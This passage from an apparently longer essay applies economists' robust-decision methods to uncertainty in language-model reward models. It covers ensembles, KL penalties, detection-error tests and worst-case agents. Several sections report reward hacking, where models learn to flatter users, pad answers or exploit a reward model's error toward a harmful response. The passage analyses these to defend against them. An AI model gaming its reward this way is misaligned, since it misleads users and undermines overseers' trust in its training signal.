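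This approach turns a set of utility functions into a set of probabilities for those functions, and data can determine how large the set of probabilities is. Jacket A is better if the first function applies more than 20 per cent of the time. Suppose each past purchase shows which function Hannah was using, and the first applied in 4 purchases out of 10. The lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is then 15 per cent, so she should buy B. With 40 purchases out of 100, the limit rises to about 32 per cent, so she should buy A. As with the farmer's rainfall records, a longer record can change the decision even if the best estimate stays the same.

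Hu and colleagues construct such sets for utility functions with many parameters. One version is an ellipsoid around the average of the observed functions, large enough to include the true average with a chosen probability. They found that the formula for its size could be far too conservative in small samples. They prefer a bootstrap, which resamples the observations many times to estimate how much their average varies. At the confidence level the analyst chooses, the width of the region falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as the permitted shift does under the detection-error rule.

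Hu and colleagues assume that the analyst can observe a person's whole utility function on each occasion, not just her choices. Their method also treats every observed function as a genuine taste, so a mistake counts towards the average as much as a considered preference does. The method still needs a common scale. If we doubled Hannah's second utility function, the share at which she should switch to jacket A would rise from 20 to 33 per cent, and we could not determine the right scale from any record of her purchases.

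## Uncertain reward models in language-model training

Companies that train language models also fit a single objective function to many people's comparisons. They then train a system that is very good at finding the function's mistakes.

### Training on a learned reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The probabilities with which the language model produces different responses are its policy. Training maximises

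average reward − κ × relative entropy of the policy to the reference policy

The reference policy is usually the model before this stage of training, and the KL coefficient κ sets how strongly training penalises departures from it. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/κ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the saver's exponential tilting with the sign reversed, since it favours high rewards. If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the trained model gives the better one 73 per cent of the time when κ is 1 and almost always when κ is 0.1.

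When the reward model is wrong, training teaches the language model to exploit its errors, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, the language model may learn to flatter the user or pad its answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the reward model's scores diverged during training from those of a stronger model used as a stand-in for human judgement.

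Even when a reward model's errors are random, picking the highest-scoring response tends to favor responses whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider sampling K responses and keeping the one with the highest score. If the errors have a variance of v and no heavy tails, the chosen response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. With a standard deviation of 1, that limit is 2.1 for 10 responses and 3.7 for 1,000.

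### The penalty formula applied to rewards

One defence is to train several reward models and be wary of responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a number the engineer tunes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the minimum with a relative entropy penalty.

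Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the penalty that Hansen and Sargent use. They replace a response's single score with a distribution p over possible rewards, such as equal weights on the scores of ten reward models. An imagined opponent may replace p with any other distribution but pays κ for each unit of relative entropy. The response then has

effective reward = −κ log E[exp(−r/κ)]

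where r is the reward and E is the expectation under p. This is the saver's multiplier rating, with reward in place of utility and κ in place of θ.

When κ is large, r/κ is small and exp(−r/κ) is close to 1 − r/κ. Its expectation is close to 1 − E[r]/κ, whose logarithm is about −E[r]/κ, so the effective reward approaches the mean. Keeping one more term in the expansion gives

effective reward ≈ mean − variance/(2κ)

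which is the third rule with λ equal to 1/(2κ). It is exact if p is a normal distribution. When κ is small, the lowest score dominates the expectation. If m of the K models give that lowest score, the formula is close to the lowest score plus κ log(K/m), and the second term vanishes as κ falls to zero. That leaves the minimum.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. If κ is 1, E[exp(−r)] is 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.838, so the effective reward is −log 0.838, or about 0.18.

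| κ | Opponent's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.9998 | −0.68 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

When κ is below 0.2, the shortcut in the last column rates the response lower than any of the ten models does. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ten scores could justify such a rating. They still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a single low score can distort the result of the exact formula and the shape of p is hard to estimate from a few models. With only five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent. For small samples they also divide by K − 1 when calculating the variance, which lowers the −2.6 to about −2.96.

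A rating below −1 would be reasonable if the ten models were a small sample from a wider range of possible rewards. The exact formula can't produce such a rating, however small κ is, because under relative entropy the opponent can't put weight on a reward that p rules out.

The opponent also treats each response separately, which makes the formula more pessimistic than a worst-case choice over ten candidate objectives. Suppose one reward model scores responses A and B at 1 and −1, a second scores them at −1 and 1, and both score response C at −0.5. Taking the minimum for each response gives −1 for A and B, so C looks best. But a policy that gives A and B equally often averages 0 under either model, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, applied to the two models, would rank that policy above C. Taking the minimum separately for each response allows every combination of the two models, much as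 Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets allow every combination of one-step models.

### One coefficient for two purposes

Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient, κ, for the policy's penalty and the opponent's. They say they do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide." An engineer could instead set the opponent's coefficient to a multiple of κ.

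The tie has some advantages. It leaves engineers with one fewer number to tune. It also handles units correctly. If someone doubles every reward and doubles κ to compensate, the effective reward doubles too, and the policy stays the same. With a fixed λ, the variance penalty would quadruple while the mean only doubled. Finally, a small κ lets the policy move far from the reference, where the reward model has seen few examples, so it makes sense to be most cautious about rewards when κ is small.

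The main objection is that engineers choose κ to control how far training moves the policy, and their choices vary widely. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used 0.2 in their own training and tried 0.01 and 0.1 for a competing method. Across that range, the ten-model response's score varies modestly under the exact formula, between −0.68 and −0.98, but under the shortcut it varies between −1.0 and −31.4.

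No test against data determines κ in either role. More comparisons may bring the reward models closer together and so narrow p, but κ represents distrust of p itself and keeps the value the engineer chose. A macroeconomist would ask whether a realistic amount of data could distinguish p from the opponent's distribution. Hahami and colleagues do not ask this or test their default in training.

They do say that the default needs well-calibrated reward models, whose spread matches their real errors. Common training methods work against calibration by treating a response that 51 per cent of people prefer the same as one that 99 per cent prefer. A tuned λ may compensate for such flaws, and tying the coefficients removes that correction.

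The attitude taken to uncertainty even determines whether the adjustment raises or lowers the reward. Under a probabilistic interpretation of the training objective, Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, κ log E[exp(r/κ)], in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. With a κ of 1, the ten-model response has an effective reward of 0.81. Someone who trusted p and maximised the expected reward would use 0.6, and someone who feared errors in p would use 0.18.

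### Errors that every reward model shares

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among reward models can't reveal an error common to all of them, so sizing the set by how much the models disagree doesn't account for such errors. Suppose ten models all overrate long answers by one point. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better, so no calculation from the scores alone can separate the two cases. Separating them requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

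Partly shared errors also make averaging an ensemble less effective than its size suggests. If J models have errors with equal variance and average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2.

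Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this problem in practice. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns from general text. But some kinds of hacking persisted because every member made similar errors. Hahami and colleagues add that, in these experiments, using the minimum of the members' scores could do worse than using the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

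### What the penalty on straying already protects against

A policy trained on a single reward model has some protection against errors in the reward if training includes a convex penalty on the policy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that such a policy is also optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an opponent who incurs a penalty for moving it away from the original.

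Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly which changes the opponent can make. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of response y, with a negative value for an increase. Under a relative entropy penalty, the opponent may choose any changes that satisfy

the sum over responses of π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/κ) ≤ 1

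where π_ref(y) is the response's probability under the reference policy. For a policy π, the worst choice is Δ(y) = κ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Substituting this into the sum gives the total of the policy's own probabilities, which is 1, so the choice just meets the limit. The average loss under π is then κ times the relative entropy, exactly the penalty in the training objective. The value of that objective is therefore a guarantee: under every reward in the set, the policy earns at least that much.

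In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a κ of 1, the opponent lowers the better response's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62. Both rewards are then 0.62, so the policy can't gain by changing how often it gives each response. With a κ of 0.1, the opponent can lower the better response's reward by only 0.07 against the trained policy. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes to the rewards, but raising κ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the guaranteed reward from 0.93 to 0.62.

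The shape of the set helps prevent reward hacking. Suppose the reference policy gives some odd response once in a thousand times. With a κ of 0.1, the opponent can lower that response's reward by 0.5 if every other reward rises by just 0.016. The set therefore hedges the policy against large reward errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, where a reward model is least reliable.

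But every reward in the set gives the reference policy an average at least as high as the original reward does. The constraint ensures this because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The penalty therefore treats the reference policy as a safe fallback, and it offers no protection if people have been overrating what the model ordinarily does.

The constraint depends on κ and the reference policy, but not on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Engineers who choose the same κ and reference policy therefore get the same set of reward changes, whether they have a thousand comparisons or a million.

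This also complicates the tied coefficient, κ. A larger κ enlarges the set of reward changes that the policy's penalty guards against, but weakens the opponent in Hahami and colleagues' formula. It may be reasonable for one kind of protection to grow as the other shrinks, but an engineer who becomes more worried about the reward can't increase both by changing κ.

A strong penalty at one stage also does not guarantee safety at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines the assumption that a model kept close to its reference during training on fixed data will be safer when it later learns from new responses. In the reasoning models it studies, more conservative early training led to more reward hacking later, when the models produced responses unlike those in the earlier data.

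### Rewards that differ without changing the choice

Recent work on reward-robust learning raises a problem with measuring the size of such a set. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the opponent an explicit budget for changing the reward. With a relative entropy penalty, they prove that

worst-case return = ordinary return − κ × relative entropy − budget

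Raising the budget only lets the opponent subtract a constant from all rewards. This lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The choice of policy depends on κ, regardless of the set's nominal size. By contrast, the farmer's radius η changed which crop to plant.

Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with a broader form of this redundancy. In a task with many steps, a designer can assign a number to every situation and add to each step's reward the discounted number for the next situation minus the number for the current one. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a constant that is the same for every policy, so the new rewards differ from the original ones but rank all policies identically. A set based on numerical distance contains many such duplicates, and an opponent that searches by trial and error wastes effort moving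 among them.

The method keeps one reward from each group of equivalents. In theory this leaves the worst case unchanged, but it makes it easier to find. On eight simulated control tasks and video games, training with the relative entropy penalty produced returns 39 per cent higher on average. That average gives most weight to tasks with large scores, and the median gain was about 25 per cent. None of the tests involved a language model.

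Language-model training has a similar redundancy with worse effects. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt give information only about differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores for that prompt doesn't change its predictions. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 0.5. B has the higher minimum score across the two models. If we add 3 to both of the second model's scores, A has the higher minimum. A has the higher mean in both cases. An engineer who uses the minimum therefore has to put the models on a common scale first, as the trustee did with utility functions.

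### Limiting an opponent who chooses the weights

Lee and colleagues use an opponent to choose how a language model should weigh several objectives during training. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the training reward applies those weights to the scores from separate reward models and adds them up. The opponent sets how often each set of weights comes up, and gradually favours those on which the model currently performs worst.

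With no limit, the opponent would put all its probability on the single worst set of weights, and training would shift abruptly whenever that worst set changed. Lee and colleagues restrict the opponent to Dirichlet distributions, which have one concentration number per objective, and keep each number between 0.001 and 100. With two objectives, both at the maximum of 100, each weight averages 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues prove that the upper limit determines how closely the opponent can concentrate on the worst weights, but they chose the value of 100 themselves rather than deriving it from data.

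They also handle differences in units by scoring the opponent on how a response ranks within its batch, so an objective with larger numbers can't dominate the opponent's choice. The language model still trains on the raw weighted sum.

On dialogue prompts with harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives, the method's average weighted reward under the weights it served worst was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. On a summarisation task it was −0.28, and one competitor did better, at −0.18. The two reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 26 per cent of the time in the first task and 44 per cent in the second. Unrelated models would agree half the time. When the objectives barely conflict, the opponent's choice of weights has less effect on the reward.

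The set in this method describes a range of users who will state what they want, so a wide set is easier to defend here than for a model that has to guess what one user wants.

### When a wider set makes the choice worse

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, tested worst-case choice where the system has to guess. In one task, a language model tutors a student in mathematics, and teachers disagree about which teaching strategy suits a given moment. A response that is good under one strategy may be poor under another, so each strategy acts as a candidate objective.

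Daheim and Gurevych used conformal prediction to size the set from data. A classifier estimates how likely each strategy is, and its errors on held-out examples determine how many strategies to keep so that the set contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. The system then generates 32 responses, and another language model rates each response under each strategy. The worst-case rule picks the response with the highest minimum rating, while the Bayesian rule picks the one with the highest average rating, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

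| Rule | Reward for tutoring responses |
|---|---|
| One response at random | 0.858 |
| Bayesian average, all strategies | 0.892 |
| Bayesian average, strategies in the set | 0.892 |
| Worst case, strategies in the set | 0.809 |

The worst-case rule did worse than picking a response at random. The classifier was right only 47 per cent of the time, so the sets had to be wide, and on average they contained 77 per cent of the strategies. More than half of the sets included giving a generic reply or telling the student the answer. Ratings were lowest under these strategies, so the worst-case rule chose responses that suited them. The Bayesian rule used the same sets without harm because it gave unlikely strategies little weight.

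In a second task, writing reviews of research papers, the sets contained 47 to 64 per cent of the possible review scores. Worst-case choice produced more actionable reviews than random choice in five of six comparisons, but less actionable ones than the Bayesian rule in all six. The narrower sets may explain the better result, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

Daheim and Gurevych also varied the number of reviews the system generated before choosing one, from 16 to 192. As the number grew, the Bayesian rule improved and the worst-case rule got worse. They suggest that overly wide sets may explain the decline. A larger pool also gives the system more chances to exploit errors in the ratings, but the Bayesian rule relied on the same rating model and still improved. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the size of the set, because it enlarged the pool of reviews and not the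 set of objectives.

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to determine the size of the set, which is closer to what macroeconomists want than the tied κ. It needs examples labelled with the right strategy, and its guarantee assumes that each example has only one right strategy. Daheim and Gurevych warn that this assumption fails when good teachers would choose different strategies.

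## A detection test for two candidate objectives

Daheim and Gurevych had examples labeled with the right teaching strategy, so they could size their set from a classifier's past errors. Engineers who fit a reward model rarely know the right objective for any example, but they do have records of which of two responses people chose. They could use these records to estimate a detection-error probability p. No published method seems to size a set of AI objectives this way, so the test below is new, but it follows the economists' steps.

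### Error rates from comparisons

An objective by itself gives no probability to a record of choices, so an engineer also needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the choice depends only on the difference in reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it as

chance of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

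where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. People choose A half of the time if the rewards are equal, 60 per cent of the time if A's reward is 0.41 higher, and 99.3 per cent of the time if it is 5 higher.

Suppose an engineer has two candidate objectives and a record of the choices made in n comparisons. The engineer picks the objective that makes those choices more probable. As with two models of income, p is the average chance of picking the wrong one.

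Suppose one objective implies that people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, and the other implies that they choose it half the time. The engineer picks the first objective if people choose A in more than about 55 per cent of the comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the engineer picks the first 14 per cent of the time when the second is correct, and the second 18 per cent of the time when the first is correct. The average of these two error rates, p, is about 0.16. With 400 comparisons, it is about 0.02.

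When choices are close to even, a simple formula gives nearly the same answers:

p ≈ Φ(−|δ|√n/4)

Here δ, which is 0.41 in the example, is how much the two objectives disagree about the reward difference between A and B. At a p of 0.10, the largest permitted disagreement after n comparisons is 5.1/√n, which is 0.51 for 100 comparisons and 0.05 for 10,000. The economists' 1/√N rule therefore also applies to outcomes that people have compared.

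In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) construct a set of rewards in a similar way. They find the reward function that best fits the comparisons, keep every other one whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the best, and choose the policy with the best worst case across the set. In large samples, a ζ of 3.3 would correspond to a p of 0.10, and a ζ of 1.4 to a p of 0.20. Zhan and colleagues instead make ζ large enough for the set to contain the true reward with a chosen probability, so a more flexible reward model needs a larger ζ. They also subtract the average reward of some reference behaviour from every policy's score, which removes any constant that one reward function adds to all outcomes.

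### High stakes that leave no trace

Suppose an AI agent tidies people's computers. People have compared many of its written summaries, but nobody has compared outcomes in which it deletes old photographs to save space. Two candidate objectives agree exactly about the summaries. One treats deleting the photographs as no worse than keeping them, while the other treats it as worse, either by 1 unit of reward or by a million.

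Each recorded choice has the same probability under both objectives, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1 and p is always 0.5. The table shows this next to the earlier disagreement about A and B.

| Comparisons of summaries | p for the disagreement about A and B | p for deletion, stake of 1 | p for deletion, stake of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
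| 400 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | Below 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the economists' models, a limit on relative entropy also limits harm. A result in Bonhomme and Weidner implies that a model at a small relative entropy e from the baseline can change a payoff's average by at most about √(2e) times its standard deviation. The farmer's thirsty crop is worth 100 or nothing, with a standard deviation of 50. With 100 years of records and a p of 0.10, the limit is 0.26 standard deviations, so the crop's average value can fall from 50 to about 37 at most. With 10,000 years of records, it can fall only to 48.7.

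A rival weather model can hurt the farmer only by making dry years more frequent, and extra dry years show up in the rainfall records. For an ordinary payoff, a rival model that is hard to detect can therefore do only limited harm, though there are exceptions, such as Uhlig's exponential loss, which has no finite standard deviation. A rival objective makes an outcome worse without changing how often it occurs, so being hard to detect does not limit the harm it can do.

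Changing the threshold for p doesn't help, because a p of 0.5 passes every threshold. If the set contains every objective that passes, the deletion of photographs has no lowest reward, and a policy with any chance of deleting them has a worst case of minus infinity. The worst-case rule then forbids every outcome that people haven't compared. If every available policy carries some chance of such an outcome, the rule can't rank them.

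Large stakes are easy to detect once somebody asks about them. If the engineer shows people three choices between deleting and keeping photographs, p falls to 0.06 when the stake is a million but only to 0.34 when the stake is 1. It is hard to know what to ask about, because an agent that acts in the world can bring about far more outcomes than anyone could list.

A weaker version of the problem affects outcomes that people have compared. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 5 under one objective and by 10 under the other. People almost always choose A under either objective, so p is still 0.26 after 100 comparisons, even though the disagreement is 12 times as large as in the 60 per cent example. That disagreement would matter if the agent had to decide how much risk to take to get A.

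### Reward scale and noisy choices

People also differ in how consistently they choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the reward difference by a "rationality coefficient". A person with a coefficient near zero chooses almost at random, and a person with a very large one almost always picks the better option. Choices depend only on the product of the coefficient and the reward difference. Multiplying the reward difference by ten and dividing the coefficient by ten therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so p between the two descriptions is 0.5 for any n. According to the survey, engineers can estimate the coefficient only if they already know the reward function for some of the choices.

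If each objective is a weighted sum of the same known scores, a convention can fix the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Suppose the comparisons imply coefficients of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity. Dividing by their sum, 0.8, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the sum measures how consistent the person is.

This works only if the person is equally consistent about everything. Suppose someone chooses the clearer of two emails 60 per cent of the time and the safer of two medical answers equally often. They may care equally about both, or they may care ten times as much about medical safety but find it much harder to judge. An agent that has to trade clarity against safety would act differently in the two cases, but these comparisons can't show which case is true. Liu, Shi and Sun report that some methods let consistency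 vary with the type of question. This is more realistic, but it means estimating more unknowns from the same choices.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) goes further and supposes that each comparison has its own level of attention and its own default, a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its reward:

log odds of choosing A = attention × (r(A) − r(B)) + default

With this much freedom, every reward function fits every set of choices. If people choose A 60 per cent of the time, the log odds are 0.41. The true objective could still favour B by 2 if attention is 1 and the default pulls towards A by 2.41. All pairs of objectives then have a p of 0.5, and more comparisons of the same kind don't change that. Without defaults, attention can still account for the size of each difference, so the choices reveal only the order of the options. An engineer can rule out some defaults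 by experiment, such as by swapping the order of the two responses, but must first think of each default to test.

### When the model of choice is wrong

An engineer who overlooks such a habit can get a small p and the wrong answer. Suppose people have no real preference between A and B, but A is always longer and they choose the longer response 60 per cent of the time out of habit. After 400 comparisons the engineer calculates a p of 0.02, but the test actually picks the wrong objective 98 per cent of the time, and more comparisons make this error more likely. Similarly, the simulated analyst who overlooked people's distortion of probabilities ended up with a set that excluded the true utility function.

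Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases in human behaviour, if an adversary chooses them, can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of how people choose. Under those assumptions, better research on human choice would produce more accurate rewards, but it wouldn't help with outcomes that nobody has compared.

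Some patterns of choice don't fit any reward function. In an example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), people choose response d over c 94 per cent of the time, c over b 64 per cent of the time, and b over d 98 per cent of the time. These preferences form a cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model has to rank the responses in a single order. If the engineer weights each pair by how often the language model produces it, the best fit ranks c above d and implies that people choose c over d about 60 per cent of the time, although they actually do so only 6 per cent of the time.

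*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says such circles arise because different qualities decide different comparisons. It also reports that comparisons of two responses can't reveal what types of people made the comparisons. If half of a population firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, a record with one choice from each person looks the same as if everyone were indifferent. Engineers need rankings of at least three responses to tell such populations apart.

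### Large datasets and new situations

With a million comparisons of A and B, a p of 0.10 permits two objectives to disagree by only 0.005. For example, one could imply that people choose A 50 per cent of the time and the other 50.13 per cent. But they can still disagree without limit about the photographs. An economist's set of models usually shrinks towards the baseline as data accumulate, whereas a set of objectives shrinks towards all those that agree where people made comparisons, and these may recommend completely different actions elsewhere.

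Economists sometimes face a milder version of this. Sargent's central bank could not learn what would happen at an inflation rate it never tried. Bonhomme and Weidner's regression has a similar problem when the instrument is weakly related to the explanatory variable, because the data then contain little evidence about whether ordinary least squares is biased. The detection-error rule then makes the neighbourhood large, but their estimator still gives a usable answer.

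Training makes matters worse by pushing the model towards the outcomes with the least data. Suppose a reward model's only flaw is that it gives its highest score to a harmful response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times. Only 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain that response, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly. A language model that fully maximised the reward would give the harmful response every time. An engineer who instead sampled 1,000 responses from the reference policy and kept the one with the highest score would get it 63 per cent of the time.

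*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the share of pairs a reward model misranks gives no limit on lost reward that holds for all problems. The danger also grows if a feature that once went with good answers stops doing so. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-output example in which the reward predicts people's judgements well in the training data, but optimising it reduces the share of outputs people would accept once the system is in use.

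### Assumptions that would limit the harm

Two objectives can't lead to very different results if they are close on every outcome. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves a version of this for agents that act over many steps. If the discount factor is 0.99 and two reward functions differ by at most 0.005 in every state, an agent that acts optimally for one loses at most 1 unit of total reward as measured by the other, in any environment. A record of comparisons can't establish that two reward functions are close in every state, so an engineer has to assume some connection between the compared outcomes and the rest.

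The simplest assumption is that rewards have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose an agent can leave a computer alone, which is worth 0.5, or run a clean-up, which has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.6 and a 10 per cent chance of an outcome nobody has compared with any other. If the floor is 0, the clean-up is worth at least 0.54, so the agent runs it. If the floor is −1, the clean-up could be worth as little as 0.44, so the agent leaves the computer alone. The decision changes at a floor of −0.4, and the comparisons provide no evidence about where the floor is.

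Setting the limits very wide to be safe requires many more comparisons. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the number that Zhan and colleagues need for a given guarantee grows with the exponential of twice the range of rewards. Widening the range from 5 to 10 multiplies the number by about 22,000. When one response is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so each choice carries little information about how much better it is.

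If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy, politeness and risk, comparisons of everyday responses can determine the weights, which then apply to responses nobody has seen. *The Missing Coefficients* states that two sets of weights are indistinguishable exactly when they give the same value to every difference between the responses that people compared. For example, if those responses never differed in risk, the weight on risk could be anything.

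*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses features to limit the harm directly. It considers every error in the weights that keeps the average squared error on the reference model's responses below some number B. The worst such error for a new response is then

largest error = √B × distance from the usual features

where the distance is in standard deviations of the reference model's responses. This has the same form as the economists' limit on a payoff, and it reconnects detectability with harm. An engineer could even take B from the detection test. If the reference model produced both responses in each comparison and choices were close to even, a p of 0.10 would give a √B of about 3.6/√n. With 10,000 comparisons, the reward of a response two standard deviations from the average could be wrong by 0.07, and that of a response 50 standard deviations away by 1.8.

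This repair is the closest of the possible ones to what macroeconomists do, but the list of features has to be complete. If the list omits whether the photographs survive, the calculated error for deleting them could be tiny and completely wrong.

An engineer can also keep the agent close to behaviour that people have judged. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their policy is at least as good as the reference behaviour and nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. However, the agent may have to pass up a much better plan because nobody has compared any plan like it with others.

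When people judge whole sequences of actions, coverage is also harder to get than it seems. If each of ten steps is twice as common under a plan as in the data, the full sequence can be 1,024 times as common. Zhan and colleagues show that some datasets cover every individual step of the best plan and still leave a gap that no number of comparisons can close.

Finally, an engineer could list several objectives and add a penalty in case all of them are wrong, as Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors do for models. The equivalent of their relative entropy penalty would measure how far an unlisted objective's predicted choices are from a listed objective's. But an objective that differs only about the photographs predicts the same choices, so an imagined opponent could choose it without penalty. The penalty would instead have to apply to changes in the rewards. The KL penalty in language-model training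 does roughly this, although no test against data determines its strength.

### When no response suits every remaining reward

Even if the true reward is certain to be in the set and people never make mistakes, a cautious rule may have no response to recommend. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026) study rewards that mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable. A learner sees prompts, several responses to each from a reference policy, and a correct label for every response. It discards every reward function that disagrees with the labels. For a new prompt, it also discards those under which none of the available responses is acceptable. The cautious rule then picks a response that is acceptable under all the remaining reward functions, if there is one.

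Sometimes this works very well. Suppose the possible responses to each prompt run from mild to extreme, and everything up to some unknown cut-off is acceptable. The mildest response is always safe. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can fail on this problem if it settles on one reward function, which marks each response as acceptable or not, before seeing the new responses.

In the next example, each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always acceptable and the second may or may not be, except on one unknown prompt where the roles are reversed. Any new prompt might be the exception, so only the first response is acceptable under some of the remaining reward functions and only the second under others. No response is acceptable under all of them, and the cautious rule returns nothing. Choosing the first response on every new prompt is much better than tossing a coin between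 the two. It fails on at most one prompt, and if that prompt were common it would probably have appeared in the training data. The coin toss, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's preference for hedging would suggest, guarantees only an even chance of an acceptable response.

Hanneke and colleagues solve the general problem with a tournament. The learner trains a comparator on the labels to pick the better of two responses, runs it on every pair, and returns the response with the most wins. Suppose 3 of 10 responses are acceptable. If the comparator is right whenever exactly one of the two is acceptable, each acceptable response wins at least 7 times and each unacceptable one at most 6 times. They prove that some such method works if and only if there is a limit on how many independent pairs the possible reward functions can rank in every combination of ways.

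The data in the two-response example are enough to choose well, but the cautious rule still doesn't work with them. A detection test would have the same weakness because it determines which objectives stay in the set, not how often each would matter. Hanneke and colleagues make favorable assumptions, and their proof would no longer establish the tournament's guarantee if the labels were noisy or the true reward were outside the set.

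### An agent's models of its environment

The economists' method transfers more easily when an AI agent knows its reward but not how its environment works. Different environment models assign different probabilities to what the agent observes, so the agent can compare them without a model of human choice.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested worst-case choice in this setting in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory in which an agent averages over some kinds of uncertainty in the usual way and takes the worst case over others. In their main experiment, an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, which pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and has to learn which lever pays more often. The safe world has no other risk, but in the risky world the better-paying lever sometimes also produces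 a loss of 1,000. The reported results imply that the chance of this loss is about 1 per cent per pull.

The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse of the two worlds. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a probability that the world is risky and choose the lever with the higher expected reward. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than someone who knows which world is the true one.

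| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protects the agent from a badly wrong prior but doesn't help when the prior is correct. When almost every world is safe, the cautious agent's median regret is 99 times the Bayesian agent's, about as much as an agent would lose by pulling the poorer lever 99 times.

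Aryal and colleagues chose the two worlds themselves rather than using a test to size the set, but a detection test would be easy to add. In the risky world, the probability of n pulls of the better lever without a catastrophe is 0.99ⁿ. The test errs only when that happens, so p is half of 0.99ⁿ, or 0.18 after 100 pulls and 0.10 after about 160. An agent with a record of 160 pulls without a catastrophe could then drop this risky world from its set and take the better lever.

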